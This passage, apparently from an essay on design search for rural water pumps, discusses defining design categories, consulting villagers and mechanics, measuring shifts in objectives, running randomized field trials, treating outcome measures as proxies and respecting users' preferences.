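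*Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025) similarly warns that kinds defined by hand may miss important relationships, and that programs trained to sort designs can inherit biases from their training data. Choosing kinds at random doesn't solve the problem. In *Discovering Quality-Diversity Algorithms via Meta-Black-Box Optimization* (2025), a search with meaningless labels did about as well as an ordinary genetic algorithm, and much worse than a search with labels that described the task. *AutoQD* (2025) avoids the engineers' categories by generating the kinds automatically, but Ding and colleagues object that automatic methods often capture whatever varies most among the current designs, so if those are mostly conventional pumps, the kinds will be conventional too.

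For the pumps, the safest choice is to define kinds by how the mechanism moves water and to let people outside the team propose more kinds. Testing a few randomly chosen designs that were dropped from the archive would show whether sorting by these kinds still causes the search to miss good designs.

### A second panel and a date for asking again

The second panel should include villagers who use the pumps, mechanics who repair them and people from villages with unusual groundwater. *Whose Preferences?* recommends a minimum number of people from each group and separate results for each, because an average can hide poor results for one group. It also warns against giving more weight to people who give longer answers, since long answers may reflect free time more than knowledge. Panel members who have only used conventional pumps should try an unusual one first.

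The team can ask the panel about the objective as well as the pumps. Shirali and colleagues propose three ways to measure the effect of letting people change an objective:

- the loss, measured by the old objective
- the gain, measured by the new one
- the largest relative loss to any one person, measured by the old objective.

Suppose the engineers use *w* = 0.5 and the panel wants 0.2. Changing from B to A lowers the engineers' score from 0.75 to 0.55, a loss of 0.20, and raises the panel's from 0.66 to 0.76, a gain of 0.10. The loss and the gain measure how much the disagreement matters to each side. They can't show who is right, because each objective gives its highest score to its own winner, so neither figure can ever be negative. That question has to be settled with the outcome measure. The third measure would reveal a village that lost heavily from the change even if the average loss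 was small.

The team also needs a date for repeating these questions, or the answers will become another fixed view. *Whose Preferences?* recommends checks before a system launches, at launch and every month afterward. Monthly checks suit software, but a pump team might wait a year for the first breakdown records. It could ask again sooner if something triggers a review, such as one group of villages having twice the breakdown rate of another. In the meantime, it can simulate ten or more rounds of searching and asking to see whether a slight preference would compound, which takes only some computing time.

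When the date comes, the team should include people who haven't seen the earlier results. If they like conventional pumps much less than the original engineers now do, the search may have shaped the engineers' taste.

### Acting on the results

Suppose the team installs the winner with conventionality in some villages and the winner without it in others, chosen at random.

| Effect of dropping conventionality on field results | Likely reason | What to do |
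|---|---|---|
| Improves them | The preference was costing villagers water | Remove the term, keep any real requirement such as parts supply, and search again among unusual designs |
| Worsens them | Conventionality stood in for something the objective left out | Use repair records to find out what, score it directly, and keep conventionality at a small weight until then |
| Changes nothing | The preference doesn't matter, or the trial was too small to tell | If the trial could have detected a difference that matters, remove the term and use conventionality only to break ties; otherwise extend the trial |

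The results may also differ between villages. If A does better than B near a parts dealer and worse elsewhere, an average difference close to zero would hide both findings. The team could install A near dealers and B elsewhere while it looks for a way to supply parts for A.

### When a trial is the wrong test

An outcome measure is also a proxy. A pump that gives water on the day of a visit may have been dry all week, and its water may be unsafe. The measure is still useful if its errors are unrelated to the engineers' preferences, since their liking for familiar pumps doesn't affect whether a pump gives water. The team can reduce the remaining risk of being misled by using two measures with different weaknesses, such as villagers' logs and a water meter. It should also keep at least one of them out of the objective, so that neither the search nor a manufacturer can optimize for it.

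Some outcomes take years to observe. A team that wants pumps that last ten years can't wait ten years to see which ones do before buying any. It can use early signs, such as seal wear after six months, if records of older pumps show that early wear predicted later failure. Those records may not apply to a pump with a new mechanism. In that case, the team should install several designs and keep its preference provisional, so that it can later compare how long each design lasts.

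Random trials and novelty search should draw only from designs that meet every safety limit, because nobody should install a pump that might contaminate drinking water to find out whether a limit was too strict. A doubt about efficiency can enter the search as a bounded prior, which a good design can eventually overcome, but the search should exclude any design that breaks a safety limit. Engineers can hold safety limits out of habit too, and the team can question those with laboratory tests, simulations and past records, without putting villagers at risk.

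Finally, some preferences don't need to be justified by outcomes. An adult may find it humiliating to push a children's merry-go-round to get water, however much water comes out, and a village may like a blue pump better than a grey one. A field trial can't show that these people are mistaken. *Whose Preferences?* uses the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between preferences about one's own life and preferences about other people's choices. It recommends respecting the first kind by default, and overriding a preference only for reasons such as serious harm to others or a judgement made under fatigue or manipulation. It also recommends giving an explanation and a chance to appeal when a preference is overridden.

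On that view, a villager's wish for a dignified pump counts without further proof, but an engineer's taste in pumps that other people will use does not. The team can still tell villagers that the pump they like is a third less efficient than A, but it should install that pump if the villagers still want it.
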